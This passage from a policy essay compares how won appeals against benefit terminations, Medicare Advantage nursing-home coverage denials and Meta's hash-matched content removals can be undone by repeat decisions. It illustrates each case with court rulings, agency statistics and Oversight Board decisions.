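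A second group of exceptions ends benefits without any finding that the claimant has improved or can work. These apply if she obtained the benefit by fraud, fails without good cause to cooperate with the review or follow prescribed treatment, or cannot be found.

The exceptions cover errors of fact and law fairly well, but they do not correct decisions in which an examiner was too lenient. However, a second examiner who takes a stricter view is not necessarily right, and repeated fresh judgments would be biased against claimants in borderline cases.

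Suppose 70% of examiners would find a claimant disabled. If a new examiner judged her each time, she would have only a 17% chance of passing five reviews in a row (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17), even though most examiners would approve her at every review. Requiring a change in her condition before another review prevents this. However, a claimant whom 70% of examiners would refuse still has a 30% chance of being approved at first and, if approved, keeps the benefit for as long as her condition stays the same.

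The exceptions also help only if examiners use them. Seven of the 11 examiners GAO interviewed were unsure when to apply them. State agencies also disagreed about the main test. Seventeen directors required a large or very large increase in the claimant's abilities, while 24 required a moderate one. These findings are 20 years old. In March 2026 the Social Security Administration announced that it would move medical reviews from the state agencies to a federal unit. This could make decisions more consistent, but the unit's examiners will still need to know how much improvement is enough.

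The exception for failing to cooperate can undo even a well-founded override. In fiscal year 2020, the agency's centrally selected reviews initially terminated benefits for 9,481 people because they had not answered local offices' requests for information and had then been suspended for 12 months. Some may have recovered and seen no point in replying, but others may have been too ill to deal with the paperwork. Among recipients of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the benefit for disabled people with low incomes, the number of these terminations fell from about 6,500 in fiscal year 2020 to 626 in fiscal year 2024, according to the Social Security Administration's *2025 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2025).

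### The UK rule for Personal Independence Payment

The Department for Work and Pensions can replace a PIP award without showing that anything has changed. Regulation 26(1)(a) of the 2013 rules on benefit decisions requires only that the department has received medical evidence from a healthcare professional or another person it has approved. An ordinary review can easily produce such evidence, because the department may send the claimant to a healthcare professional who writes a report. The only legal question is then whether the claimant meets the conditions for PIP now.

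Her earlier award still has some effect because tribunals must give reasons for their decisions. The leading decision is the Social Security Commissioner's *R(M)1/96* (1995), about a man who had lost part of his right leg and had arthritis in his left hip and spine. He received mobility allowance, an earlier benefit, in 1991. When he applied to renew it in 1992, officials refused, saying he could walk well enough. He said his walking had got worse, but a tribunal agreed with the officials.

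The Commissioner held that the earlier award created no presumption in the man's favour. But a tribunal that decides differently must explain why, unless the reason is obvious from its findings. Otherwise, he wrote, its decision is "bound to lead to a feeling of injustice".

A tribunal can properly explain a difference from an earlier award only if it knows what that award was based on. In *BB v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2017), Judge Hemingway of the Upper Tribunal held that a tribunal must at least consider adjourning to obtain the evidence behind the earlier award.

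For the woman with the spinal injury, the two countries' rules would work out as follows:

| Situation at the next review | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Same findings, stricter examiner | Benefit continues | Award may end, but a tribunal that agrees must explain why |
| An operation has helped | Benefit ends if she can now work | Award may end if she no longer meets the conditions |
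| The earlier decision-maker misread a test | Benefit may end under the error exception if she can now work | Award may end |
| The earlier evidence is missing | Benefit generally continues if the agency cannot reconstruct it | A tribunal must consider adjourning to obtain it |

The UK rule is better at correcting lenient awards, because nobody has to prove that the first decision was wrong. But its protection comes late. The cases concern the reasons that tribunals give, so a claimant who does not appeal may never learn why the department now sees her differently. (Medicare's instruction to state what has changed, which applies to care that an appeal has restored, falls somewhere between the two.)

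### A tribunal award withdrawn after a report of no change

The Upper Tribunal's *MK v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2025) shows that a successful appeal may settle little. The department refused MK's claim for PIP, and he appealed. In 2022 a tribunal awarded him the standard rate of the mobility component from 27 October 2020 to 28 October 2023.

In September 2022 MK filled in a review questionnaire. He reported that his mobility had not changed and that he needed a family member's support to plan and follow a journey. A healthcare professional assessed him in November, and on 8 November the department ended his award, almost a year before it was due to expire.

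MK appealed again, and in September 2024 a second tribunal upheld the department's decision. It made only two points about his ability to plan and follow a journey. He could drive an automatic car, which suggested that he could plan a route, and he had travelled to Slovakia, which meant finding his way through an unfamiliar airport.

The case then went to the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law. MK had applied late because he could not find a representative in time. The first-tier judge refused his application without considering whether to extend the deadline, but Upper Tribunal Judge Jacobs admitted it in the interests of justice.

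MK's representatives argued that the second tribunal had not identified the legal ground for replacing his award. Judge Jacobs agreed, but held that this made no difference because the healthcare professional's report satisfied regulation 26(1)(a), which does not require any change of circumstances. MK could still argue that nothing had changed, and the tribunal then had to consider the earlier award alongside the rest of the evidence.

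He won on the second ground, that the tribunal had not dealt adequately with the evidence, including the basis of the 2022 award. The department itself supported this ground. The tribunal had not properly investigated or explained what his driving meant for his claim. The trip was a single event, and airports have signs and a layout designed to guide passengers, so getting through one is not comparable to finding the way along a road or through traffic. Judge Jacobs did not need to rule on the third ground, that the tribunal had relied on events after the department's decision, because the error on the second ground was enough to set the tribunal's decision aside. He added that it was unclear whether the trip was before or after the department's decision, and that the new panel could investigate this if it mattered.

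On 13 August 2025, 33 months after the department stopped MK's award, he set the decision aside and sent the case to a new panel, but this did not restore the award. By then, the period the first tribunal had granted was long over. The new panel has to consider MK's entitlement from 8 November 2022 entirely afresh, and it may refuse him again if it gives adequate reasons.

Under a rule like the US one, the department would have had to compare MK's condition in November 2022 with the evidence behind the tribunal's award. His driving would have mattered only if it showed an improvement or a serious error in that evidence. The department might still have ended the award, but not merely because a new assessor took a different view.

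### Reviews before the date a tribunal recommended

An override can also lose some of its value before anybody makes a new decision. Tribunals often recommend that the department not reassess a claimant for a certain number of years. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE, reported that the department was calling people for reassessment sooner than tribunals had recommended. The department's system sent automated notices that did not reflect the tribunal's decision, and staff did not check them until the last minute. By then the claimant had suffered the stress of expecting another assessment. JUSTICE recommended that the system update automatically after a tribunal decision.

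JUSTICE learned of the problem from people it consulted and gave no figures, so it is hard to say how common it was. It is also unclear whether the department has fixed it. In a 2024 post on the disability charity Scope's forum, *Tribunal won but award letter states will write sooner*, Gee23 reported that a tribunal award lasted until August 2026 but the department had written that it would get in touch after August 2025. This is weak evidence of a continuing fault, because the department normally begins a review before an award ends, and Gee23 mentions no recommendation from the tribunal about when to reassess.

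The usual interval between reviews has clearly lengthened. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) statistics, since April 2026 most new awards to people aged 25 or over last four years, with a review after three. After a successful review, the next award lasts six years, with a review after five. Fewer reviews mean fewer chances to lose an override, but a longer default does not make the system follow a tribunal's recommendation for a different interval.

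### How often terminations fail on appeal

About half of US decisions to end disabled workers' benefits are reversed on appeal. In fiscal year 2016, examiners decided to end benefits for 40,744 disabled workers. By February 2021, the Social Security Administration had reversed 50% of these decisions, 18,167 at reconsideration, the first stage of appeal, and 2,242 at later stages. Very few cases were still pending. For fiscal year 2020, the agency expected 10,657 of 19,200 terminations of disabled workers' benefits to stand after all appeals.

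The agency got much more favourable results from its own quality checks, in which it judged 96.7% of the review decisions it sampled in fiscal year 2020 to be accurate. But this rate covers continuations of benefits as well as terminations, and continuations are far more common, so the error rate among terminations could still be high. Some reversals may also result from evidence the examiner never saw. Even so, examiners working under a strict change condition evidently end many benefits that the agency later restores.

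In the UK, the rate at which tribunals overturn Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decisions depends heavily on whether unchallenged decisions are counted. In November 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that tribunals had overturned 3% of initial PIP decisions made between April 2021 and March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, 2026). That percentage includes decisions nobody challenged, such as awards that fully satisfied the claimant. Tribunals overturned 65% of the initial decisions they heard. For reviews of existing awards between 2021 and 2025, they overturned 1% of all decisions and 80% of those they heard.

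Counting only hearings also leaves out appeals that the department concedes beforehand. Claimants appealed against about 4% of review decisions, and in 45% of those appeals the department changed its decision in their favour before a hearing. That is roughly 1.8% of all reviews, more than the share that tribunals overturned.

None of these figures is a recurrence rate, because neither the US tables nor the UK statistics track successful claimants to their next review. The US tables group terminations by the year of the first decision, and the UK statistics track a decision only through to its appeal. The 80% can't be used instead, because it combines people like MK, whose award came from a tribunal, with people whose award came from the department. To count repeat appeals, the department would have to link each appeal to the same claimant's later reviews and record which awards under review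 came from a tribunal.

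## Repeated terminations of care after a won appeal

The credit and benefit records lack a recurrence rate, and nursing-home coverage in the United States comes closest to providing one. A patient there can win an appeal and receive a new termination notice the following week, and the same organisation reviews both terminations.

Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of them are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, regardless of how much care the member needs. The plans must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers, including up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, where patients get daily nursing or therapy while recovering from injuries such as a broken hip. Some insurers use software to predict how long a patient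 will need to stay, but the largest insurer says its clinicians make every final decision to stop paying. If so, the overrides in this section reverse decisions that are at most semi-automated.

### From one notice to the next

A plan authorises a stay and then checks whether the patient still needs it. If it decides she doesn't, she must receive a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before payment stops, according to AAPACN's *Resident Advocacy During Medicare Advantage Appeals*, a guide for nurses in these facilities. She can then appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that Medicare hires to review these decisions. A physician there reads her records and decides whether she still needs daily skilled care.

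If she wins, the plan must keep paying, but only until it or the facility decides again that she no longer needs the care. In Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2024), a participant described a typical sequence. A plan set Thursday as the last covered day, the family appealed on Wednesday, and the reviewer ruled in their favour. On Monday the plan asked for an update and then issued a new notice. Acentra, the review organisation for 29 states, confirmed that a plan may do this and that the patient may appeal each time.

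Losing an appeal is much worse for the patient, who may have to go home, than for the plan, which can try to end her care again within days. She can ask for a second review, but it may take 14 days, and if the reviewer again agrees with the plan, she has to pay for the care she received while waiting. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* reports an average charge of $415 a day at one Connecticut nursing home, which would come to $5,810 over 14 days.

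The Connecticut home was treating Patricia Maynard, an 80-year-old retired school cafeteria worker, after a hip replacement. Her UnitedHealthcare plan decided to stop paying although her doctors disagreed. She appealed and got her coverage back, but a few days later she received another notice. A lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit law group, said the cycle repeated ten more times.

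### What Acentra's review counted

In January 2026 Acentra presented a review of nursing-facility appeals from May 2024 to April 2025. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, Lipschutz's paper for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, gives the review's main results, some of them from a trade-press report. Medicare Advantage members made 93% of the appeals but were only 51.6% of the Medicare population in Acentra's states. Of their notices, 27% were repeats within the same stay, averaging 2.7 repeats per patient. One patient received 12 notices. In repeat appeals, reviewers disagreed with the plan 77% of the time.

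The 27% is almost certainly a share of the notices that patients appealed, not of all notices. Acentra Health's newsletter *Case Review Connections* (2024) reported that repeats made up 24% of Medicare Advantage appeals between May and July 2024. A later issue (2025) reported 26% between November 2024 and January 2025. In traditional Medicare, the share was 10% in both periods.

The average of 2.7 probably covers only the patients who received a repeat notice. It can't cover everyone who appealed, because out of 1,000 appeals, 270 would concern repeat notices and 730 would concern first notices, or only about 0.4 repeats per patient. On the first reading, about 100 patients received a repeat, or 14% of the 730. If the 2.7 also includes each patient's first notice, the share rises to about 22%.

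These figures also allow a rough estimate of the recurrence rate. ACPA's *News to Note* (2026), a newsletter for physician advisers, reports from the same webinar that reviewers sided with the patient in 48% of Medicare Advantage appeals. If the percentages all refer to the same appeals, 1,000 of them would divide as follows:

| Type of notice | Appeals | Patient wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
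| First notice in a stay | 730 | 272 | 37% |
| Repeat notice | 270 | 208 | 77% |
| All | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |

A plan normally has no reason to send a second notice unless the patient won the first appeal. The 270 repeats therefore followed about 56% of the 480 wins, and reviewers reversed the plan again after about 43% of them. The true recurrence rate is probably higher because these figures omit repeat notices that nobody appealed.

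ACHCA (2026), an association of nursing-home administrators, reports that Acentra reviews 25,000 coverage appeals a month, 83% of them from skilled nursing patients. If the percentages from the review still hold, about 5,200 of these monthly appeals are repeat appeals by Medicare Advantage members, who win about 4,000 of them.

### Which repeats are lost overrides

Reviewers agreed with the plan in the other 23% of repeat appeals. Many of those patients had presumably recovered enough to leave, so the new notice was justified and the earlier override no longer applied.

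Some of the 77% may not be lost overrides either. A patient may have improved since her last appeal but still need daily care. The plan would then be wrong about her needs, but it would not have ignored the earlier decision. Other wins don't depend on the patient's health. The autumn issue of Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* (2025) warns that the patient wins automatically if medical records arrive late or the request form lacks required details. The plan then has to issue a new notice if it still wants to stop paying, much as a credit bureau might delete a debt because the lender missed a deadline. Acentra has not reported how often these automatic wins happen.

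There is some evidence that patients had not recovered between notices. Acentra's February 2025 newsletter reported that patients' mobility was even more impaired when they received a repeat notice. But this may only mean that sicker patients are more likely to win the first appeal and so receive a second notice.

Acentra also found that 92% of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when they received a notice, which is hard to reconcile with a 48% win rate. The 92% may come from a smaller sample of records or include people who needed therapy but could have received it at home. The 77% is a better guide to how often the repeat notices were wrong, because it is based on actual decisions.

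### The odds of winning five times

As with repeated disability reviews, the chance of winning every appeal falls with each additional one. If each repeat appeal had an independent 77% chance of success, about 27% of patients would win five in a row (0.77^5 ≈ 0.27).

The appeals are not independent, because the same patient brings them with much the same injury and records. Suppose 60% of patients have a 95% chance of winning each appeal and the other 40% have a 50% chance. The average chance of winning a single appeal is still 77%, but about 48% of patients would win five in a row. This calculation assumes that a patient keeps appealing and that her chance of winning stays the same, though it should fall as she recovers.

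Lipschutz describes Mrs S, an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who had broken her leg. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks of therapy, but the first termination notice came after seven days, when she still needed 24-hour care and a hoist to get out of bed. She appealed six times in about six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week gathering records and phoning the insurer. After the last denial, she stopped appealing and left. Her pressure wounds worsened, and surgeons amputated her leg. The case shows how much work it can take to defend an override, though one case cannot show that she would have kept the leg if she had stayed.

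### Length-of-stay predictions

The best-known prediction tool is nH Predict, owned by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, the tool searches millions of medical records for patients of similar age, diagnosis and health, and uses them to estimate what care a patient will need and for how long.

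A tool like this could easily produce repeated notices if a plan treats the estimate as a deadline. Unless somebody updates the prediction, a patient with a predicted stay of 16 days is over the limit on day 17 and still over it on day 24, whatever a reviewer decided in between. Jessica Whitley, Acentra Health's chief medical officer, said plans often repeated denials at regular intervals, such as weekly. Acentra's *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026) lists reliance on timelines, instead of individual clinical review, among the possible causes of repeated appeals. But an employee working from a calendar would produce the same pattern, and Acentra's figures do not separate algorithmic decisions from human ones.

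Patients and their advocates have noticed that coverage often ends on the date the tool predicts. Ken Drost's plan in Wisconsin tried to stop paying after exactly the 16 days naviHealth had predicted, although he still needed help to get out of bed. He lost two appeals, but the insurer agreed to pay just before the hearing on his third. Judith Sullivan's nH Predict report did not mention her surgical wound or that she could not climb the stairs to her front door. She also lost two appeals, and a judge then sided with UnitedHealthcare.

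NaviHealth told KFF Health News that plans do not use the tool to make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealthcare said that medical directors or other clinicians make all final decisions to deny or shorten coverage. Since January 2024, federal rules have required plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a health professional with relevant expertise review such denials. Acentra's review began four months later, so these rules did not stop the repeated terminations.

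Repeated terminations also occur in traditional Medicare, where the nursing facility decides when a patient is ready to leave. They are much rarer there, even though stays are longer (39 days on average, against 26 in Medicare Advantage), which leaves more time for a second notice. Something about Medicare Advantage plans probably makes repeats more common, but it could just as easily be the way the government pays the plans as the software they use.

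### Why plans check again so soon

The plans have a reason to check often. Someone recovering from a hip operation is expected to improve within weeks, so a decision that she needs daily therapy can go out of date far sooner than one about a permanent disability. UnitedHealthcare also argues that many members prefer care at home, and that limits on these checks would prevent plans from managing care as Congress intended. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, acknowledges in its *Report to the Congress* (2026) that such controls may eliminate unnecessary care, but warns that they can also delay or deny care that patients need.

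Nursing facilities have the opposite incentive. Charlene Harrington, who studies how the government pays them, told KFF Health News that their profits depend mainly on occupancy and length of stay. ACPA notes that patients in traditional Medicare most often leave on day 20, the last day before they have to pay part of the cost. A participant in Acentra's 2024 webinar reported hearing therapists say they felt guilty about billing Medicare for patients who were no longer progressing but kept winning appeals.

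These patients may still have qualified, since Medicare also covers skilled care that maintains a patient's condition or slows its decline. But reviewers rely heavily on records that the facility's own staff write, so a high win rate could reflect generous records as well as bad decisions by the plans.

### Stating what has changed

Since January 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has instructed plans that lose an appeal and then terminate care again in the same episode to "detail the specific change(s) in the enrollee's condition since the previous appeal". A plan that follows this instruction has to look at the earlier decision before completing the form.

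The instruction is weaker than the medical improvement standard for disability benefits. The plan has to give its explanation only after the patient appeals, in a second, more detailed notice, so someone who gives up after the first may never learn what is supposed to have changed. The instruction also does not say that the patient wins if the plan shows no change. Acentra still describes the central question as whether the patient needs daily skilled care now.

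The reviewers' method may not reveal that the patient's condition is unchanged since her last successful appeal either. Whitley (2024), in *Unlocking Insights*, explained that reviewers compare how well the patient moved before her illness, on admission and at the time of the appeal. The comparison did not include the date of her last successful appeal. A reviewer who follows these steps could decide the case correctly without noticing that the plan had made the same argument the week before. Adding that date would be a small change, because Acentra should already have the records from the earlier appeal.

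Lipschutz takes Acentra's findings as a sign that plans pay too little attention to the instruction, but eight of the 12 months reviewed came before the instruction took effect. Medicare Advantage plans also had an extended deadline for adopting the revised form, according to Acentra's February 2025 newsletter. A fair test would compare repeat notices before and after that deadline. Lipschutz also wants CMS to turn the instruction into a regulation with escalating penalties. AAPACN's guide, published after a June 2026 federal report, still describes the instruction as guidance.

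### A pause after each win

When CMS proposed its Medicare Advantage rules for 2024, it also asked whether patients who win an appeal should get more than two days' notice before coverage can end again. It never adopted such a change. The Center for Medicare Advocacy had proposed requiring plans to wait at least 14 days after losing an appeal before issuing another termination notice, and then to prove a significant change in the patient's condition.

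If each appeal took two days and a 14-day pause followed every win, Mrs S's plan could have sent three notices in those six weeks instead of six. But the pause would also keep some overrides in force for too long. A patient who recovered two days after winning would remain covered for another 12 days, a long time when the average stay is 26 days. Letting the plan act sooner if it can document a clear improvement would reduce this problem, although plans that already misjudge patients' needs might overuse the exception.

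### What the regulator knows

In 2022 a CMS spokesperson described Maynard's repeated appeals as part of the usual process. The agency could not tell KFF Health News how many patients had lost nursing-home coverage this way or how many had regained it. CMS can fine plans or end their contracts for substantial violations, according to its *2025 Part C Part D Program Audit Enforcement Report*.

More recent federal figures concern admissions to nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed. For appealed denials by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%. These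 rates are not comparable with Acentra's 48%, because the insurers were reversing their own decisions and the patients had not yet been admitted.

The inspector general made three recommendations about these denials, including that CMS address any faults in the initial reviews. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree with the recommendations. The inspector general also called on CMS to regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. Similar data on terminations, with each notice linked to any earlier appeal in the same stay, would let CMS calculate a recurrence rate for every plan and contractor. To measure the effect of prediction tools, CMS would also need the predicted end date and a record of whether anyone revised it after the patient won.

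## Applying a reversal to matching posts and accounts

A social media platform's decision about one image can affect everyone who posts it, whereas a Medicare appeal concerns one patient. Software searches for copies of the image and treats them all alike, so even after a user wins an appeal, the platform may remove the same picture again when she or anyone else posts it.

The best-documented cases involve Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, publishes detailed accounts of the cases it takes. At Meta, a human judges an image, software applies that judgment to copies of it, and human reviewers handle appeals.

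### How one decision reaches every copy

Meta's Media Matching Service banks store images and videos that its reviewers have judged. In a comment to the Board, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, described how the matching probably works. Software computes a match key, a string of characters called a hash, from each banked image and each image that users post, then compares the hashes. The method tolerates small edits, such as a watermark or a rotation, but text written across the picture will probably prevent a match.

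The consequences of a match depend on the bank. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, put a warning screen over them, or leave them alone if reviewers have found the image harmless. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan posts already online.

Matching does not reassess whether an image breaks a rule. If a reviewer adds a harmless picture to a bank of forbidden ones, the system repeats the mistake until somebody removes the picture.

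### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers with raised batons, apparently beating and kicking a person on the ground.

A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank meant for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the comment, the system matched it and Meta removed it. The comment had three views, and nobody had reported it.

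The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but cited a different reason, its rule against inciting violence. It did not accept that both decisions were wrong until the Board had selected the case, and it restored the comment about a month after removing it.

Meta had also removed the cartoon from other users' posts. Users appealed against 215 of these removals, and reviewers found the cartoon acceptable in 210 of the appeals (98%), yet it was still in the bank when the case reached the Board. The Board knows how many copies Meta removed in total, but Meta did not let it publish the number, arguing that the total would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

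Meta had the information it needed to correct the mistake. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's comment. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for reviewing it.

### Why restoring a post leaves the bank unchanged

Granting an appeal changes the status of one post. The image's bank entry is a separate record that stays the same unless the platform sends the appeal result there too. Leaving a stranger's wages in a claimant's file is a similar mistake, but a wrong bank entry harms anyone who posts the image.

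If a user had won her appeal over the cartoon and reposted it the next day, the bank could have removed it again. The 215 appeals may include such cases, because the figure counts removals, not people. A bank that scans existing posts could even remove the restored copy, unless the platform exempts it.

Deleting one hash may not be enough either, because a platform may hold several hashes of the same image. Technology companies share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Its database held 2.3 million hashes for 320,000 images and videos, or about seven for each, according to forum figures cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology. If a platform's own banks are similar, a correction has to cover every hash of the image.

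A reversal can therefore have at least three scopes:

| Scope | What the platform has to correct | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This post | The status of the post | The bank removes the next copy |
| All matching posts | The bank entry and earlier removals of the image | Users keep the penalties they received for posting it |
| This person's account | Strikes, reduced reach, and any later suspension that depended on them | A new copy brings a new strike if the bank entry remains |

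After the Board took the Colombian case, Meta restored the other copies and cancelled the related strikes and account limits. The Board's rulings formally bind Meta only on the post under review, but its charter requires Meta to assess whether it can feasibly apply the decision to identical content in a "parallel context".

### What the Board recommended and what Meta built

The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images that draw many successful appeals, limit the time between flagging an entry and removing it, and publish error rates for its banks by policy.

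Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, contains the company's answers. Meta agreed to implement the first two recommendations in part. It rejected the third because, it said, error rates for single banks might confuse readers and would not show mistakes that a later step corrects. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the figures without explanation, but later steps had not corrected the cartoon's entry despite 210 successful appeals.

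Meta also described an "appeals circuit breaker", which some of its teams already used. It pauses a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed, so that staff can review the entry. If they find the image harmless, they can move it to an "ignore" bank to protect future copies. For some established banks, Meta said its teams pulled out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review.

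The circuit breaker would have helped a great deal in the Colombian case. Suppose it pauses an entry once at least five appeals, and at least half of those decided, have succeeded. Only five of the 215 appeals failed, so it would have paused the cartoon's entry by the tenth decision at the latest.

The success rate matters because people also appeal when an entry belongs in the bank. If a thousand supporters of a terrorist group appeal over its recruitment video, and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of the appeals, about 50 succeed. A rule that counted only successful appeals would pause the entry, but a rule that also required a 50% success rate would not.

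Meta later built a system to detect sudden surges in matches. In its update for the second half of 2024, Meta said the system flags banked items that match a large volume of harmless content. The system pauses enforcement while staff review the item, which they should do within 36 hours.

In its latest update, in the appendix to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta marks the recommendation on time limits as complete, though still only "in part". If staff miss the target time for reviewing a surge, the system now permanently suspends enforcement against the item. This is a substantial improvement for users, because a harmless image no longer stays banned when nobody reads the alert.

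It also risks leaving a video of a mass shooting online if the video produces a surge of correct matches and the review is late. Meta's summary of the new process refers to high volumes of matches but does not explain how the system identifies such cases. Meta gave the Board the full documentation confidentially. The Board had also asked for a year of data showing that Meta was meeting its time limit, but the entry marking the recommendation complete does not mention that data.

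A surge detector is less useful to someone whose image few others post. Suppose a bank wrongly contains a photograph of a woman's artwork, and she reposts it every few months. Her posts will never cause a surge, so she may have to win the same appeal each time. To protect her, Meta would need to review the bank entry after one successful appeal, or at least after a second by the same person.

The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed a more direct remedy of letting users appeal the bank entry as well as the removal. Meta would then have to tell users that a match caused the removal. The group also wanted moderators to be able to challenge entries they think are wrong.

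### When the same image breaks the rules elsewhere

A good argument against extending every reversal to all copies is that a picture of people killed in a terrorist attack may be propaganda in one post and evidence of a crime in another. If a journalist wins an appeal over such a picture and the platform moves it to an "ignore" bank, the attackers' supporters can post it freely.

Symbols raise the same difficulty. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes two Instagram posts with the Odal rune, an old letter that neo-Nazis also use. One had the rune in its caption, under pictures of a woman in a "Defend Europe" T-shirt with a rifle on it. The other showed drawings of the rune around a sword and described part of its early history. Meta removed the first post and left the second up, and the Board agreed with both decisions. A hash of one picture would not match the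 other, but the posts show how much a symbol's context can matter.

The reviewer's reason should therefore determine how far a reversal extends. If she finds the picture itself harmless, as with the police cartoon, the bank entry is wrong. If the picture is acceptable only because a journalist is reporting on it, the entry may still be right for other posts. A platform could record the difference by asking the reviewer to choose between "this image is acceptable" and "this use is acceptable".

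Even the second answer is a reason to stop automatic removal, because the software cannot tell the journalist's post from the others. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that platforms should remove matches automatically only when the material breaks the rules in every context, as child sexual abuse material generally does, and have a person review all other matches.

Suppose users post an image 1,000 times and 100 of the posts break the rules. Automatic removal takes down 900 acceptable posts, and an "ignore" entry leaves up all 100 bad ones. Reviewers who misjudge 5% of posts would wrongly remove 45 and miss five, but they would have to do 1,000 reviews. Reviewing every post may be too much work for a popular image but is manageable for most others.

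Reviewers may do worse than this if they can see why the system flagged the post. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a label connecting a picture with dangerous organisations could influence reviewers. The Colombian user's failed appeal is consistent with that warning, but nobody has shown that the label caused it.

### A music video restored and removed again

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) describes a post that a user lost, recovered and lost again within a few weeks. In January 2022, an Instagram account promoting British music posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The track is drill, a style of rap whose lyrics often describe street violence.

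London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta to ask it to review every post containing the track, which they feared could provoke gang retaliation. Specialists at Meta decided that the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting and amounted to a veiled threat, so they removed the clip.

The account holder appealed within hours. Users could not normally appeal specialists' decisions to Meta, because ordinary reviewers lack the information the specialists had. Through human error, Meta let this appeal proceed, and an ordinary reviewer found the clip acceptable and restored it. Eight days later, the police made a second request and the specialists removed the clip again. Meta notified the user of both removals but did not mention the police.

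The restoration reversed a human decision, so it was not strictly an override. It also isn't obvious that the specialists should have respected it. They knew about the local violence and the reviewer did not, so Meta could regard the restoration as the mistake. But the Board's account mentions no new evidence behind the second police request. The Board concluded that Meta had never had enough evidence of a credible threat and that the clip should have stayed up.

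The specialists could have reconsidered the appeal openly by recording why the reviewer had restored the clip and what she had not known. The user would then at least have had a stated reason to respond to.

Meta's staff also removed 52 other posts containing the track, including one by Chinx (OS) himself. They added the clip to a bank, which led to another 112 automatic removals. Restoring only the first post would have left all of these removals in place.

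When Meta removed Chinx (OS)'s own post, the resulting strike pushed his account over the limit, and Meta disabled it. Six months later, an automatic process permanently deleted the account while the Board's case about the track was still open. When the Board asked Meta to refer the rapper's post as well, the post no longer existed. The Board recommended that Meta preserve accounts and content in such cases, since a reversal can't restore what the company has already deleted.

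### Strikes and suspensions after a reversal

The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* was its first on a permanently disabled account. The Board upheld Meta's ban on a user who had threatened a journalist, but criticised how the company handles bans in general.

According to the decision, Meta may add a strike to an account when it removes a post. The first strike usually brings only a warning, while later ones can exclude the account from recommendations or stop the user from broadcasting live. If the user reaches the limit, Meta disables the account. Strikes expire after a year. Meta does not give strikes for posts more than 90 days old for most violations, or more than four years old for severe ones. The 90-day limit reduces the damage when a bank scans old material.

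A wrong strike can affect decisions about unrelated posts. Suppose a platform disables accounts at the fifth strike. A photographer has three deserved strikes when a bank wrongly removes a cartoon she posted and gives her a fourth. She then breaks another rule, receives a fifth strike and loses her account. Two months later, she wins her appeal over the cartoon.

She now has four strikes, one below the limit. But cancelling the mistaken strike won't reopen her account unless the platform also reconsiders the decisions that depended on it, which requires a record of which strikes led to each penalty. Without the appeal, the strike would have expired within a year, but the ban would have remained.

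Even with perfect records, a reversal cannot undo some of the harm. If it ends a 30-day limit on live broadcasts, the user has still lost the days before the reversal. If the platform starts recommending an account again, posts published while it was excluded may never reach the audience they would have had.

A ban can also cause further bans. The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, mostly from users who did not understand or accept their own bans. Some said that Meta had disabled their new accounts because it does not allow banned users to return. If the first ban was wrong, disabling each new account repeats the error. The Board has no authority to hear these complaints as appeals, so it is unclear how many were justified.

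Meta has made it easier for users to have strikes removed without an appeal. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, over 7.1 million Facebook users became eligible to have strikes removed by learning about its policies in one three-month period. This can help a user whose strike was a mistake, but it does not establish that Meta was wrong to remove the post, so it gives Meta no reason to correct the bank.

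### Complaint figures and court orders in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to complain to a platform about removed posts and restricted accounts. The platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. As with the GDPR's right to contest a decision, this does not settle how the platform must treat later copies of a restored post.

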